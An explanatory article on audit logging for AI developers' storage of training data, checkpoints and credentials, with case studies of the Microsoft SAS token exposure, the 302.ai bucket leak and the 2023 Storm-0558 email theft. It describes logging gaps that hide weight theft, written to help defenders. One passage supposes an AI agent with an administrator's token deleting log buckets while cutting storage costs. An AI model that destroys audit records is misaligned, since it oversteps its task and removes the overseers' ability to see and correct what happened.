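# Access logging and detection of misuse in AI development data infrastructure

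## Where AI developers keep their data and how access is recorded

Access logging is the automatic recording of requests to a computer system, including who made each request, what they asked for, when, from where, and whether they got it. Security staff use the resulting record, called an audit log, to spot misuse as it happens and to reconstruct it afterwards. At organisations that build AI models, the most important logs cover the storage for training data, saved copies of models, code and test results. Researchers, administrators, contractors, automated jobs and AI agents all have legitimate reasons to use this storage, and someone with a stolen key can send requests that look just like its owner's. Whether anyone detects the misuse depends on what the log contains, how long the developer keeps it, and whether anyone checks it.

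### What a developer stores, and where

Developers train language models mostly on text and code, which they filter heavily. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes collecting source code from the code-hosting site GitHub, cleaning it down to about 2.7 trillion tokens (word fragments), and selecting the best 600 billion. A developer therefore has both raw and processed data, and programs that convert one into the other. Video complicates this because decoding the footage expands it by an amount that is hard to predict. *BatchWeave* (2026) separates the preparation jobs from the training jobs and has them exchange data through object storage, a type of cloud storage that holds files as separate objects in containers called buckets. Each read or write is a separate request that the store can log.

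Training then produces checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and of the training process. Engineers need them to restart after a crash, pause a run for a more urgent job, find where a run went wrong, or study how a model develops, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). One checkpoint can consist of hundreds or thousands of files.

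Software saves checkpoints on a schedule. The Ling team chose its schedule using a formula in which saving every √(2880C/F) minutes wastes the least time, where C is the number of minutes each save takes and F is the number of times the run fails each day. For the trillion-parameter Ling-1T, they set the interval at 48 minutes, or 30 checkpoints a day. Most developers cannot keep every checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a system that discards older checkpoints, keeps one every 5,000 steps or so for evaluation, and runs a scheduled job that copies finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, an object storage service. Because a program may have a legitimate reason to send a whole model out of the training cluster at any hour, an illegitimate copy is harder to pick out.

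The other stores are smaller but may be just as attractive to an intruder. Code repositories hold the training software. A package mirror is an in-house copy of public software libraries. OpenAI built its research containers to install packages from mirrors, which reduced their direct contact with the internet and made them more reliable. A secrets manager holds the passwords and keys to the other systems. Developers also store evaluation results, and *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) counts accuracy figures and loss values among the assets of the training stage, along with datasets and weights.

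Developers centralise these stores partly for convenience. *Thomson* (2026) describes a system in which the main cloud object store holds the authoritative copy of every dataset and model, and a lineage record lets engineers recover exactly which data went into a released checkpoint. A new cluster in another region can join the system without anyone rewriting the jobs. In the job advertisement *Software Engineer, Compute*, OpenAI's storage team describes a layer that puts several cloud and in-house object stores behind one simple interface.

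Security is another reason to centralise storage. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, says that keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems is a prerequisite for many other controls. If one copy is on a weaker system, an attacker can steal it from there, however well the others are protected. The drawback of centralising is that a single credential can give access to a great deal of data.

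The access record is never complete. *Thomson* keeps local replicas beside its processors because the cloud provider charges for data that leaves. A job that reads from a replica sends no request to the cloud store, so the cloud store's log has no entry for it, and an investigator would need the replica's own log. *PRISM* (2026) contrasts production training, where sensitive data sits under tight access control, with research storage, where people typically work on open data with minimal barriers. Know-how spreads furthest, partly through conversations, which storage logs don't record. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can sit on a secured server while researchers' code and findings are on hard drives, in collaboration tools and in people's heads.

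### Who holds the credentials

A credential is whatever a caller presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a key or a token. A privileged credential, most obviously an administrator's, lets its holder read, change or administer far more than an ordinary user can. Many people have credentials that open the weights because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, collecting data, pre-training and post-training take many teams. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have this access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND notes that third-party auditors may also have privileged access to internal networks.

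Software also needs credentials. A training job or nightly backup signs in with a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. *K2-Horizon*'s training runs are submitted under dedicated accounts, which determine their priority on a shared cluster. Such an account can identify the run without identifying the engineer who started it. Programs often use bearer tokens, which grant access to anyone who presents them, without further proof of identity. A signing key, the secret a system uses to create tokens, is even more dangerous because anyone who obtains it can create new tokens that other systems accept as genuine.

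AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses its next step, are the newest holders of access. OpenAI's research containers could give an agent a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI meant its network controls to address risks including "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". Attribution means tying a logged action to a particular person, job or agent. If an agent uses its user's token, the log will record everything the agent does under the user's name.

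### Why permission is not enough

When a request arrives, the store checks that the credential belongs to a known identity and that the identity's permissions cover the requested action on that object. If both checks pass, the store sends the file. Neither check covers the purpose of the request, so a researcher who is allowed to download a checkpoint for testing could also download it to sell, as could a thief who has stolen her credential.

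Least privilege, the rule that each identity gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage an identity can do. *Threat Modeling for AI* observes that a training job normally needs only to read its datasets, so a developer can deny it write access. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a service that requires several people to approve access to storage containing model weights, and whose grants for sensitive resources expire unless renewed. Limiting access takes continual work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still reducing standing privileges and improving its collection and monitoring of security logs. Even narrow permissions cannot separate legitimate use from misuse, because a researcher who needs to read a checkpoint for work can also misuse that access.

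Telling misuse from legitimate use depends on context. Many security teams feed their logs into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects records from many sources and raises alerts. A checkpoint download at 2 a.m. means little by itself, but it is more suspicious if the same key appeared on an unfamiliar machine an hour earlier and somebody widened its permissions the previous evening. Combining weak signals about one identity or machine in this way is called correlation, and it produces false alarms as well as true ones. A decoy credential is a planted key or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use raises an alert, and that alert needs less interpretation.

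### One log entry, field by field

All of this depends on individual log entries. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes sample entries from its logging service, CloudTrail. The invented entry below follows the same pattern and records one request for one piece of a checkpoint.

| Field | Invented value | Question without an answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | role "eval-runner", session "job-48213" | Who or what made the request? |
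| Credential | temporary key ending in 7Q2M | Which key must the developer revoke, and where else has it appeared? |
| Action | read object | Did the caller copy the file, replace it or delete it? |
| Object | bucket "checkpoints", run 17, step 120,000, piece 412 | Which model is at risk? |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 02:14:09 UTC | What else was happening, and was the job running at that moment? |
| Source | 203.0.113.40, command-line tool | Did the request come from the training cluster or from elsewhere? |
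| Bytes | 4.8 billion sent | Did the whole piece leave, or a fragment? |
| Result | success | Did the caller get the data or a refusal? |

Even when a field is present, it may not help an investigator, and identity fields are the most common problem. The entry above contains a role, which is a set of permissions that many users can take on temporarily, so the role's name alone does not show who was using it. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes a remedy called source identity. An administrator can require users to identify themselves when they take on a role, and the entries for their actions in that role then include their original identity. The administrator has to set this up beforehand because it cannot be added to existing entries. The key's identifier may also be blank for security reasons, and then an investigator who suspects one of a user's two keys cannot tell from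 the entry which to revoke.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes the other fields. The time field records when the request finished, by the clock of the machine that served it. An entry can arrive late, with a note giving the reason. If an AWS service made the request on someone's behalf, the source field may contain only the service's name, and an investigator needs another log to identify the particular machine. No field records success, so the investigator has to infer it from the absence of an error code. In AWS's sample, the byte count is in an optional section for additional data, which varies by type of event.

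That last field, the byte count, can distinguish a full copy of a checkpoint from a routine check. Suppose the checkpoint has 512 pieces of the same size. A full copy produces 512 entries and about 2.5 terabytes of outgoing data. An engineer who reads the first few kilobytes of each piece to check its format also produces 512 entries, with the same identity, action and objects, and only the byte counts differ. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists insider access to stored model files among the routes to model theft, and argues that defenders should work out which evidence would reveal each route. Volume is an obvious candidate for detecting a bulk copy.

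Even a perfect log entry does not include the reason for the request. To learn whether there was a legitimate reason for job 48213 to access run 17, the investigator must check the job scheduler or the approval records, or ask the person who launched the job.

### Changes to the system and reads of the data

The invented entry is a data-plane event, a logged read, write or deletion of the stored data itself. A control-plane event is a logged change to settings, permissions or infrastructure, such as the creation of a user, a new rule on a bucket or a command to stop logging. An investigator wants both. If an administrator gave "eval-runner" access to the checkpoints at 01:50, the control-plane log contains the change and the administrator's identity, which can establish that the role was able to read the files from then on. The investigator needs the data-plane log to find out whether it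 did.

Data-plane events are far more numerous than control-plane events, so CloudTrail leaves them out of its logs unless the customer selects them and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* lists scores of resource types whose data-plane events a customer can log, including agent registries, the identities under which agents run and the vaults that hold their tokens.

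### Four ways a log can fail

An access event may never be logged, either because the developer did not turn on data-plane logging or because the read went to a local replica that keeps no record. Investigators cannot recover the missing entry later. When a company publicly says it found "no evidence" of access to a bucket, it may have examined a full set of entries or had none to examine, and the statement is accurate in both cases.

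Sometimes the access was logged, but the developer has since deleted the entry. Retention is how long an organisation keeps its logs, and dwell time is the interval between the first unauthorised access and its discovery. If retention is 90 days and dwell time is 200, then by the time the intrusion is discovered, the logs from its first 110 days are gone, including the entry that would have shown how it began.

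A complete log can also fail to identify who accessed the data. If forty researchers and their agents share one service account, the log can show that the account read the checkpoint at 02:14, but not which researcher or agent used it. Keeping the logs longer would not help. Separate credentials or a source identity on each session would, but only if the developer had set them up before the event.

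In the remaining case, the log entry exists and identifies one actor, but nobody acts on it. Perhaps no rule matched it, an alert went to a queue that no one watched, or an analyst judged it harmless. More logging does not fix this and may make it worse, since every new source gives people more to read. The remedy is staff with the time and authority to act. Google DeepMind describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises who has access to which part of the model infrastructure and how each person uses it. In 2024, OpenAI confirmed only that it had a "mosaic of detective controls". Withholding the details is a sensible precaution against intruders, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether anyone would notice misuse.

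## Microsoft's exposed AI research storage and what cloud logs leave out

In July 2020, a researcher at Microsoft published a link for downloading some image-recognition models. The link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files, and it worked, with at most a brief lapse, until June 2023. Wiz, the security company that found the link, published the fullest account, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, and Microsoft (2023) published a shorter one. Neither company said whether a stranger had read the private files during that time, which an owner needs a log of reads to determine.

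### A link to the whole account

The link was in "robust-models-transfer", a public GitHub repository belonging to Microsoft's AI research division. It pointed to a private storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A storage account can hold many buckets, which Azure calls containers. To let outsiders download the models, the researcher had used a shared access signature (SAS) token, a bearer token that forms part of a web address. The creator of a SAS token can restrict it to one file, to reading only, and to a few hours, but this one covered every file in the account and allowed full control.

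Wiz found backups of two employees' workstations in the account, containing passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. Because the token allowed writing as well as reading, a visitor could also have deleted files or replaced the published models with harmful ones. Other researchers would then have downloaded the harmful models from an address they trusted.

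The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. An expiry date gives the owner a chance to reconsider whether access is still needed and how broad it should be. On 6 October 2021, someone extended the token's expiry by thirty years, to 2051. Wiz's researchers found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, 1,069 days after it first appeared.

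Microsoft could have caught the exposed link sooner. The company periodically rescans the full history of its public repositories for leaked credentials, and it acknowledged that this scan had detected the link but that the finding "was incorrectly marked as a false positive". Microsoft said it had fixed the cause. It also widened a separate check that it supplies to GitHub, which had looked for links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. The wider check also flags tokens whose permissions or lifetimes look excessive, whatever they point to.

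Microsoft finished investigating on 16 August 2023 and concluded that the exposure had posed no risk to customers. It said no customer data had been exposed and no other internal services had been put at risk. These claims are mostly about what the account contained, and Microsoft could establish them by looking through the files. It would have needed access logs to find out who had opened the files, and neither company said whether the researchers had turned on logging for that account.

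If they had not, Azure would still have kept summary figures on storage activity for up to 93 days by default, according to Wiz. An administrator could use these figures to find accounts where people were using SAS tokens. On the day of the report, the figures would have gone back to about 21 March 2023, covering less than 9% of the time the link had been public. Because they were aggregates, they would not have shown that a particular person had taken a particular backup.

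Full logs would have made misuse unusually easy to identify. Everyone who downloaded the models used the same token, so the token could not distinguish legitimate users from intruders, but the names of the requested files could have. Outsiders had a good reason to request the models but none to request workstation backups. An alert on any use of the public token outside the models' folder would have produced few false alarms.

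### Why nobody could list the tokens

The way Azure made these tokens was part of the problem. A user chose the scope, permissions and expiry date on a form. The user's browser then fetched the account key, the master secret for that storage account, and used it to compute a signature over those settings. The link contained the settings in readable form and the signature. When a request arrived, Azure could check the signature using its own copy of the key and, if it was valid, serve the file.

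A token's signature proves that it is genuine, so Azure kept no list of the tokens people had made. The user signed the token on their own machine, so this did not produce a control-plane event either. An administrator who inspected the account would have found it private, with no indication that a link to everything in it was on a public website.

The only way to cancel an account SAS, the type of token Microsoft's researchers used, was to replace the account key, which also cancelled every other token signed with that key. In an AI team, those could include links that running jobs depend on. An administrator who did not know how many tokens existed could not predict what replacing the key would break.

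Request logs filled only part of the gap. Wiz noted that Azure's logs would include the permissions of each SAS token used and the key that had signed it. But administrators had to enable the logs separately for each storage account and pay by request volume. Unused tokens would not appear in the logs.

Azure already had safer types of token in 2023. A service SAS could refer to a stored access policy, a set of terms held in Azure, and an administrator could cancel the token by deleting the policy. A user delegation SAS lasted at most seven days and was tied to the identity of the person who created it. Administrators could also forbid SAS tokens on an account. Microsoft recommended lifetimes of an hour or less, with software requesting new tokens as needed. It also recommended an expiry policy to help detect long-lived tokens.

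A one-hour limit is sensible for a link used by a training job, which can request another, but a link in a repository's instructions may need to work for someone who finds it a year later. For such links, Wiz recommended a dedicated storage account for material meant for outsiders, so that an overly permissive token would expose only files the team had already decided to share.

Outside researchers can help find such links, but there are limits on how far they are allowed to investigate. In a later case involving SAS tokens, Trend Micro, another security company, passed on Microsoft's advice for similar research. Microsoft said that using a token to reach someone else's data breaks the rules of its reward programme for reported flaws, and that researchers should simply report a token that looks too permissive. The rule protects the data, but it also means that only the owner can establish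 what the token opened and who had used it, and the owner depends on its logs to do so.

### What the clouds record by default

Like CloudTrail, Google Cloud by default logs changes to storage settings but not reads of stored files, unless the customer enables a further log. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says this log is off by default because such logs "can be quite large". In 2023, Azure provided summary figures by default and logged individual requests only on accounts where someone had enabled logging. The table compares the main logs for Amazon S3 and Google's Cloud Storage.

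| Log | On by default? | Does it include reads of files? | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail control-plane events | Yes, with 90 days of free history | No | About 15 minutes |
| CloudTrail data-plane events | No, and each one costs money | Yes | About 5 minutes |
| S3 server access logs | No, but delivery to a bucket is free | Yes, though some may be missing | A few hours |
| Google Admin Activity logs | Yes, and customers cannot disable them | No | Seconds |
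| Google Data Access logs | No | Yes, except for public files | Seconds |
| Google usage logs | No, customers enable them for each bucket | Yes, including public files | About 15 minutes after each hour ends |

Amazon customers can log reads in two ways, and many would want both. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail, whose entries include far more about the caller's identity. Server access logs have other advantages, such as recording the size of each object. They also include requests with invalid credentials, which CloudTrail leaves out, so repeated attempts to use a revoked key may appear only in the server access logs.

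AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that those logs are delivered on a "best-effort basis", that an entry may arrive long after the request or never, and that the log "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". AWS says that losses are rare, but a missing entry still doesn't prove that nobody read a file. Customers' usage reports, which AWS prepares for billing, may include requests that are absent from the log, so an investigator can compare the two. AWS may also miss some requests in the first hour after a developer enables logging, so a developer who turns it on during an incident may have an incomplete record of that hour.

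CloudTrail is quicker, but AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives five minutes as an average and says the time "is not guaranteed". An alert based on these entries will usually come after the first files have been copied, but it may still come in time to stop a copy that takes hours.

Google's audit logs arrive within seconds, which makes them better for raising alarms. However, Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* states that they do not track access to public objects. Google's overview explains that this helps to protect the identities of people who visit without signing in. If a company makes a private bucket public by mistake, its audit logs will therefore omit the visits it needs to investigate. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends the separate usage logs for public access, but the company must have enabled them for that bucket beforehand.

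The Android app Video AI Art Generator & Maker kept about 8.27 million media files, more than 12 terabytes, in a Google bucket that required no authentication, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026). The bucket seemed to contain everything users had uploaded since the app's launch in June 2023. The developers secured it soon after researchers contacted them. Even if they had paid for Data Access logs throughout, those logs would not have recorded anonymous downloads.

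Google's logs also omit the caller's email address and network address when a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console. Administrators can exempt named accounts from Data Access logging, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, which suggests internal testing accounts as an example. Exemptions reduce noise, but reads by exempt accounts leave no entry, so someone should review the list of exemptions as carefully as the list of administrators.

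Google Cloud, however, lets a program attach up to four labels to each request, such as a job number, a user's name or the reason for the access, and copies them into the log entry. These labels help with attribution. If forty researchers share a service account, for example, a job label could show which job made a request. The caller supplies the labels, so a thief could invent them or leave them out. They are most reliable when the developer's own job scheduler adds them and an alert reports any request without a label.

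### What it costs to log every read

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data-plane events that CloudTrail delivers, with no free allowance. Suppose a developer keeps a training set as 500 million small objects, one for each web page or image. A job that reads every object once generates 500 million events:

500,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $500

Ten passes over the data cost $5,000. The developer also pays to store the log, and pays again for each additional copy of it.

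If engineers pack the same data into 50,000 large files of 10,000 records each, and the job reads each file with a single request, one pass generates 50,000 events and costs five cents. If the software fetches each file in 100 parts, the cost rises to $5 because AWS charges per event. With the larger files, each log entry identifies 10,000 web pages instead of one, and an investigator cannot tell which pages the caller went on to use.

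If a stolen key read 200 of the large files, the developer could not tell from the logs which records were taken. It must assume that all two million records in those files are compromised, and may have to notify everyone whose personal data they contain. The training software could keep its own list of the records it used, but this would only help with questions about legitimate training jobs, because a thief would not be using that software.

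Logging access to model weights costs much less. Reading the hypothetical 512-piece checkpoint from the earlier example generates 512 events, which cost about a twentieth of a cent. Saving 30 such checkpoints a day, the rate used for Ling-1T, adds about a cent and a half a day. Most of the logging cost comes from training data stored in small objects, and much of that data may be public text. A developer with a limited budget can log every request for checkpoints, code and private data, and log the rest more selectively.

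AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data-plane events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, and *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* suggests leaving out frequent requests of little value, such as those that fetch an object's description without its contents. Selective logging depends on somebody knowing which buckets are sensitive. Microsoft's researchers were using their storage account to give away open models. An administrator trying to save money on logging could reasonably have given that account low priority, unaware that it also held backups.

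A complete log of 500 million events is too long for anyone to read. In November 2025, AWS introduced two services to help. One condenses data-plane events into five-minute summaries, which, according to AWS's *Aggregating data events*, show the most active users, the most common actions and the error rate. AWS (2025) described the other as a way to detect unusual activity automatically, such as a surge in deletions. AWS charges $0.03 per 100,000 events for the summaries, and the same for each type of anomaly monitored. For one pass over the small objects, that adds $150 for the summaries and $150 for each type of anomaly.

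The second service looks for unusual rates of requests and errors, so it should be better at detecting someone who deletes a million files than someone who copies a single checkpoint. The 512 reads from copying the checkpoint would barely change the request count of a bucket that serves millions of reads an hour. An alert based on bytes sent would work better for detecting the copying, but the developer would have to build it from the individual log entries.

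Customers pay extra for the log entries they most need in other services as well as storage, and paid log tiers mattered in the 2023 theft of US government email.

### Protecting the log from the people in it

The administrators of a storage system appear in its logs, but by default they may also be able to delete those logs. An AI agent using an administrator's token may be able to delete them too, and could do so without intending harm. For example, if asked to cut the storage bill, it might start by deleting a bucket of old log files.

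The first protection is to put the logs under the control of someone other than the research account's administrators. A company can have CloudTrail send events from all its accounts to one bucket in a central account, as AWS recommends for large organisations. Someone with full control of the research account then has no control over the log bucket. This works only if the two accounts have different administrators, which a small company may find hard to arrange.

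Write-once storage, which Amazon offers as Object Lock, prevents files from being deleted or overwritten until a set date. It protects against mistakes and compromised administrator accounts, but everything must be stored until that date. How long to keep the files is partly a legal question.

Amazon's free log is harder to protect in these ways. AWS delivers server access logs at no charge only to a bucket in the same account as the storage they record, and that bucket cannot have a default Object Lock period. Customers can send these logs to another account through a paid service. A team that chose the free option may therefore have its only record of reads where its own administrators can erase it.

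Integrity checks can show that someone changed a log file after it was delivered. They rely on a hash, a short code computed from the whole contents of a file, which changes if even one character of the file does. If the logging service signs the hash with a key that the customer's administrators do not have, they cannot alter the file and then produce a matching signature. According to AWS, CloudTrail offers this kind of validation, but the server access logs do not. The check cannot restore the original file or reveal events that CloudTrail never recorded.

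Someone who cannot alter old log entries might still stop new ones from being recorded. AWS's *Logging management events* lists changes to the logging setup as control-plane events, which CloudTrail records by default, so a developer can set an alert for whenever somebody creates, changes or stops a log. The alert should go to someone other than the storage administrator. Google goes further by not letting customers disable its Admin Activity logs, so changes to buckets and their permissions are still recorded even if someone turns off all optional logging.

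Logging can also stop by accident, for instance when someone deletes the bucket that receives the logs. Alerts triggered by suspicious entries will then not fire. A simple safeguard is to check for expected entries. If a backup job reads 512 pieces every night and the log has no entries for it one morning, either the backup or the logging has failed, and an engineer needs to know either way.

The logs themselves are sensitive because they contain bucket and file names and reveal the habits of the people who use the storage. Google Cloud requires a role beyond the ordinary log viewer's to read Data Access entries in their standard location. But if a customer copies the entries to its own log bucket, anyone with permission to read that bucket can read them.

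### What outsiders could learn about 302.ai

Microsoft investigated its exposure and published the result. The public learned much less about the exposure at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' AI models through one interface. In August 2026, the Cybernews researchers who had also found the photo app's bucket discovered that anyone could open an Azure bucket belonging to 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to the site's report, *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*.

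Images, video and audio made up most of the volume. The bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the models' replies, some of which included home addresses and dates of birth. It also contained business records, including conversations from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, and documents about language model research.

The researchers discovered the bucket on 2 August and first contacted the company on 11 August. They observed that it was closed on 8 September, four weeks after that message. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* nevertheless calls the company's response prompt and takes it as a sign that the leak was unintentional. The leak may well have been unintentional, but the speed of the response doesn't show who had read the files before the bucket closed.

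Cybernews wrote that it had "no evidence that malicious actors accessed or downloaded the data", and added that others might have found the bucket the same way its team did. Visitors to an open bucket cannot see who else has accessed it. Only the owner, or the cloud provider on the owner's behalf, could have a record of earlier visits, so the researchers would have had no evidence of a theft even if one had occurred.

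TechRadar lists questions that remained open, including how long the bucket had been unprotected, whether anyone else had found it first and whether anyone had copied the files. 302.ai could answer the first from a control-plane log if it still had the entry for the change that made the bucket public. Answering the other two would require a data-plane log. Even a complete one would identify anonymous visitors only by network address, though it could show how much each address had downloaded. The company had not replied to Cybernews when the article appeared, and the published accounts do not indicate whether it kept either log.

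File dates don't show when a bucket became public. The oldest file shows roughly when the owner began storing data there, but the bucket may have been public from the first day or private for years before someone changed a setting.

Customers could find out little more than the researchers. A business that sent its support conversations through 302.ai could check its own records to see what it had sent, but had to assume that all of it had leaked. The people who had typed their details into the business's chatbot may never have heard of 302.ai. A business can improve its position only in advance, through a contract that requires the supplier to log reads of stored data, keep the logs for a stated period and hand them over after an incident.

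## The 2023 theft of US government email and who had the logs to see it

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read the email of senior US officials in mailboxes that Microsoft hosted. The theft did not involve AI, but unlike the exposures at Microsoft's research division and 302.ai, it allows a comparison between victims with and without a detailed log of who opened their mailboxes. The group used the same method against many organisations in the same weeks. The State Department had such a log, and few if any of the other victims did, so the case is close to a natural experiment on how useful these logs are.

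The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

### A key that could open any mailbox

Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board describes it as affiliated with China. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to make tokens that the mail service accepted as genuine. A flaw in Microsoft's checks meant the tokens also worked for organisations' accounts, so the group could use the key to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

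Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after a large outage linked to that process. It had no alert for keys that were too old.

The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The first known access was on 15 May, and Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June.

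### One log entry and one alert

Exchange Online can record a MailItemsAccessed event when a person or program opens mail. This is a data-plane event, equivalent to a logged read in object storage. Each entry includes the user's name, the network address and an identifier for the application that opened the mail. The application identifier turned out to be the useful field for detection. The name doesn't help when a token is forged, because it belongs to a real user who is allowed to read that mailbox.

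The State Department's security staff had three years' experience with unusual access to mailboxes. According to the Board, they had used the log to list every application that opened mail at the department, and had written a rule, called Big Yellow Taxi internally, that raised an alert when activity departed from the usual pattern. They noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before. State rated the alert as moderate but still investigated, and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. According to the dates State gave the FBI, the group had been in its official mailboxes since 13 June, about two days before State noticed.

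*Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that the application in the suspicious entries did not normally open mailboxes there. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. CISA later imitated the group's method of exporting email and judged that the group could not have avoided creating these entries.

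Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took about ten days to establish that the tokens were forged. After Microsoft cancelled the key, any further use of it had to be hostile, much like use of a decoy credential. The group's failed attempts to use the key helped Microsoft determine how far the intrusion had spread. A storage log that omits requests with invalid credentials, as CloudTrail does, would have missed comparable attempts.

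### What victims without the log could learn

Before the intrusion, the MailItemsAccessed log came only with Microsoft's premium licences, G5 for governments and E5 for businesses. Microsoft did not generate the entries for customers on cheaper plans, as arishojaswi (2024) confirms in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, a post on a Microsoft blog. Microsoft turned the log on for victims as it identified them, but it captured only what happened afterwards.

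| Victim | Detailed log beforehand? | Who noticed, and when | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Yes | Its own staff, 15 June | Most of the affected mailboxes, and the application involved |
| Commerce Department | No | Microsoft, 23 June | Activity after 23 June, and earlier activity only from what Microsoft chose to share |
| UK organisations | No | Microsoft, from 19 June | Too little to verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity |

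Microsoft initially told Commerce that the group had taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Some of Microsoft's information came from monitoring that only its own teams could use. Commerce asked for those logs and received an incomplete set. Federal rules already required agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for 30 months, but Commerce could not keep entries that Microsoft had never created for it.

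The UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation gathering victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice wrongly suggested that the group was stealing tokens from them.

The State Department's own view of the theft was also incomplete. It had identified twelve affected mailboxes by 24 June, but it identified a thirteenth only later, from a server that the group had rented and the government had seized.

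The comparison does not isolate the log's effect on detection, because State differed from the other victims in more than its licence. It had experienced staff and a rule they had written for this kind of problem, and CISA specialists were already there looking for intruders. The Board wrote that buying the log would not have been enough, and that few organisations analysed it in detail. As far as CISA and the FBI could tell, the log was necessary for this detection, but a premium customer who never read it would probably have missed the group too.

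The evidence on investigation is stronger. Commerce had a security team, asked the right questions and got Microsoft's help, but still could not reconstruct the first two weeks of the intrusion.

According to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), Microsoft identified the victims by looking for MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application identifiers, much as State's rule had done. Microsoft could look across all its customers, but it did not detect the intrusion until one of them called.

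### Why Microsoft could not explain the theft of its key

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) described the most probable way the group had obtained the key. It said that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and that a snapshot of the crashed program, which wrongly contained the key, reached the corporate network, where the group later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft had no log of the group copying the snapshot and attributed this to "log retention policies".

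Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. It told the Board so in November and corrected the public post on 12 March 2024. The Board disagreed with Microsoft that the errors in the post were "not material", because customers had been judging their own risk in the belief that Microsoft had found the flaw and fixed it. In its correction, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure system through operational errors and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

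Microsoft had 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months into the investigation, it had not confirmed any of them. CISA dates the theft to late 2021, but the Board concluded that Microsoft did not know when it had happened.

Retention is only part of the explanation. The group was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and the State Department's call came 22 months later. Older logs might have let Microsoft test its theory by checking which files the engineer's account had opened, but only if the system holding the snapshots recorded reads. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* calls the retention limits understandable for activity that might have stretched over two years, but notes that because of them Microsoft could account for only part of what the group had done.

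The start of the email theft is also uncertain because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep the relevant logs for 30 days. Microsoft published a start date of 15 May, but the Board heard that the group may have been reading mail before then. Thirty days before State's call was 17 May, so the published date is suspiciously close to the earliest date the logs would have covered. However, Microsoft found that the first malicious activity came days after the group set up its servers, which fits a start in May.

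Customers who wanted to check for themselves ran into the same problem. Foley (2023), in *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*, quotes the analyst Wes Miller as saying that Microsoft was telling customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. By September 2023, customers on the cheaper E3 plan could look back only to June 2023, and E5 customers to September 2022. Only customers who had been exporting their logs to their own systems since 2021 could follow the advice in full.

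The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and cancelled in 2023, this would mean keeping the earliest entries for about nine years. The storage should be affordable because few people or programs have reason to access a signing key, so the log should be short.

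### Free logs and their limits

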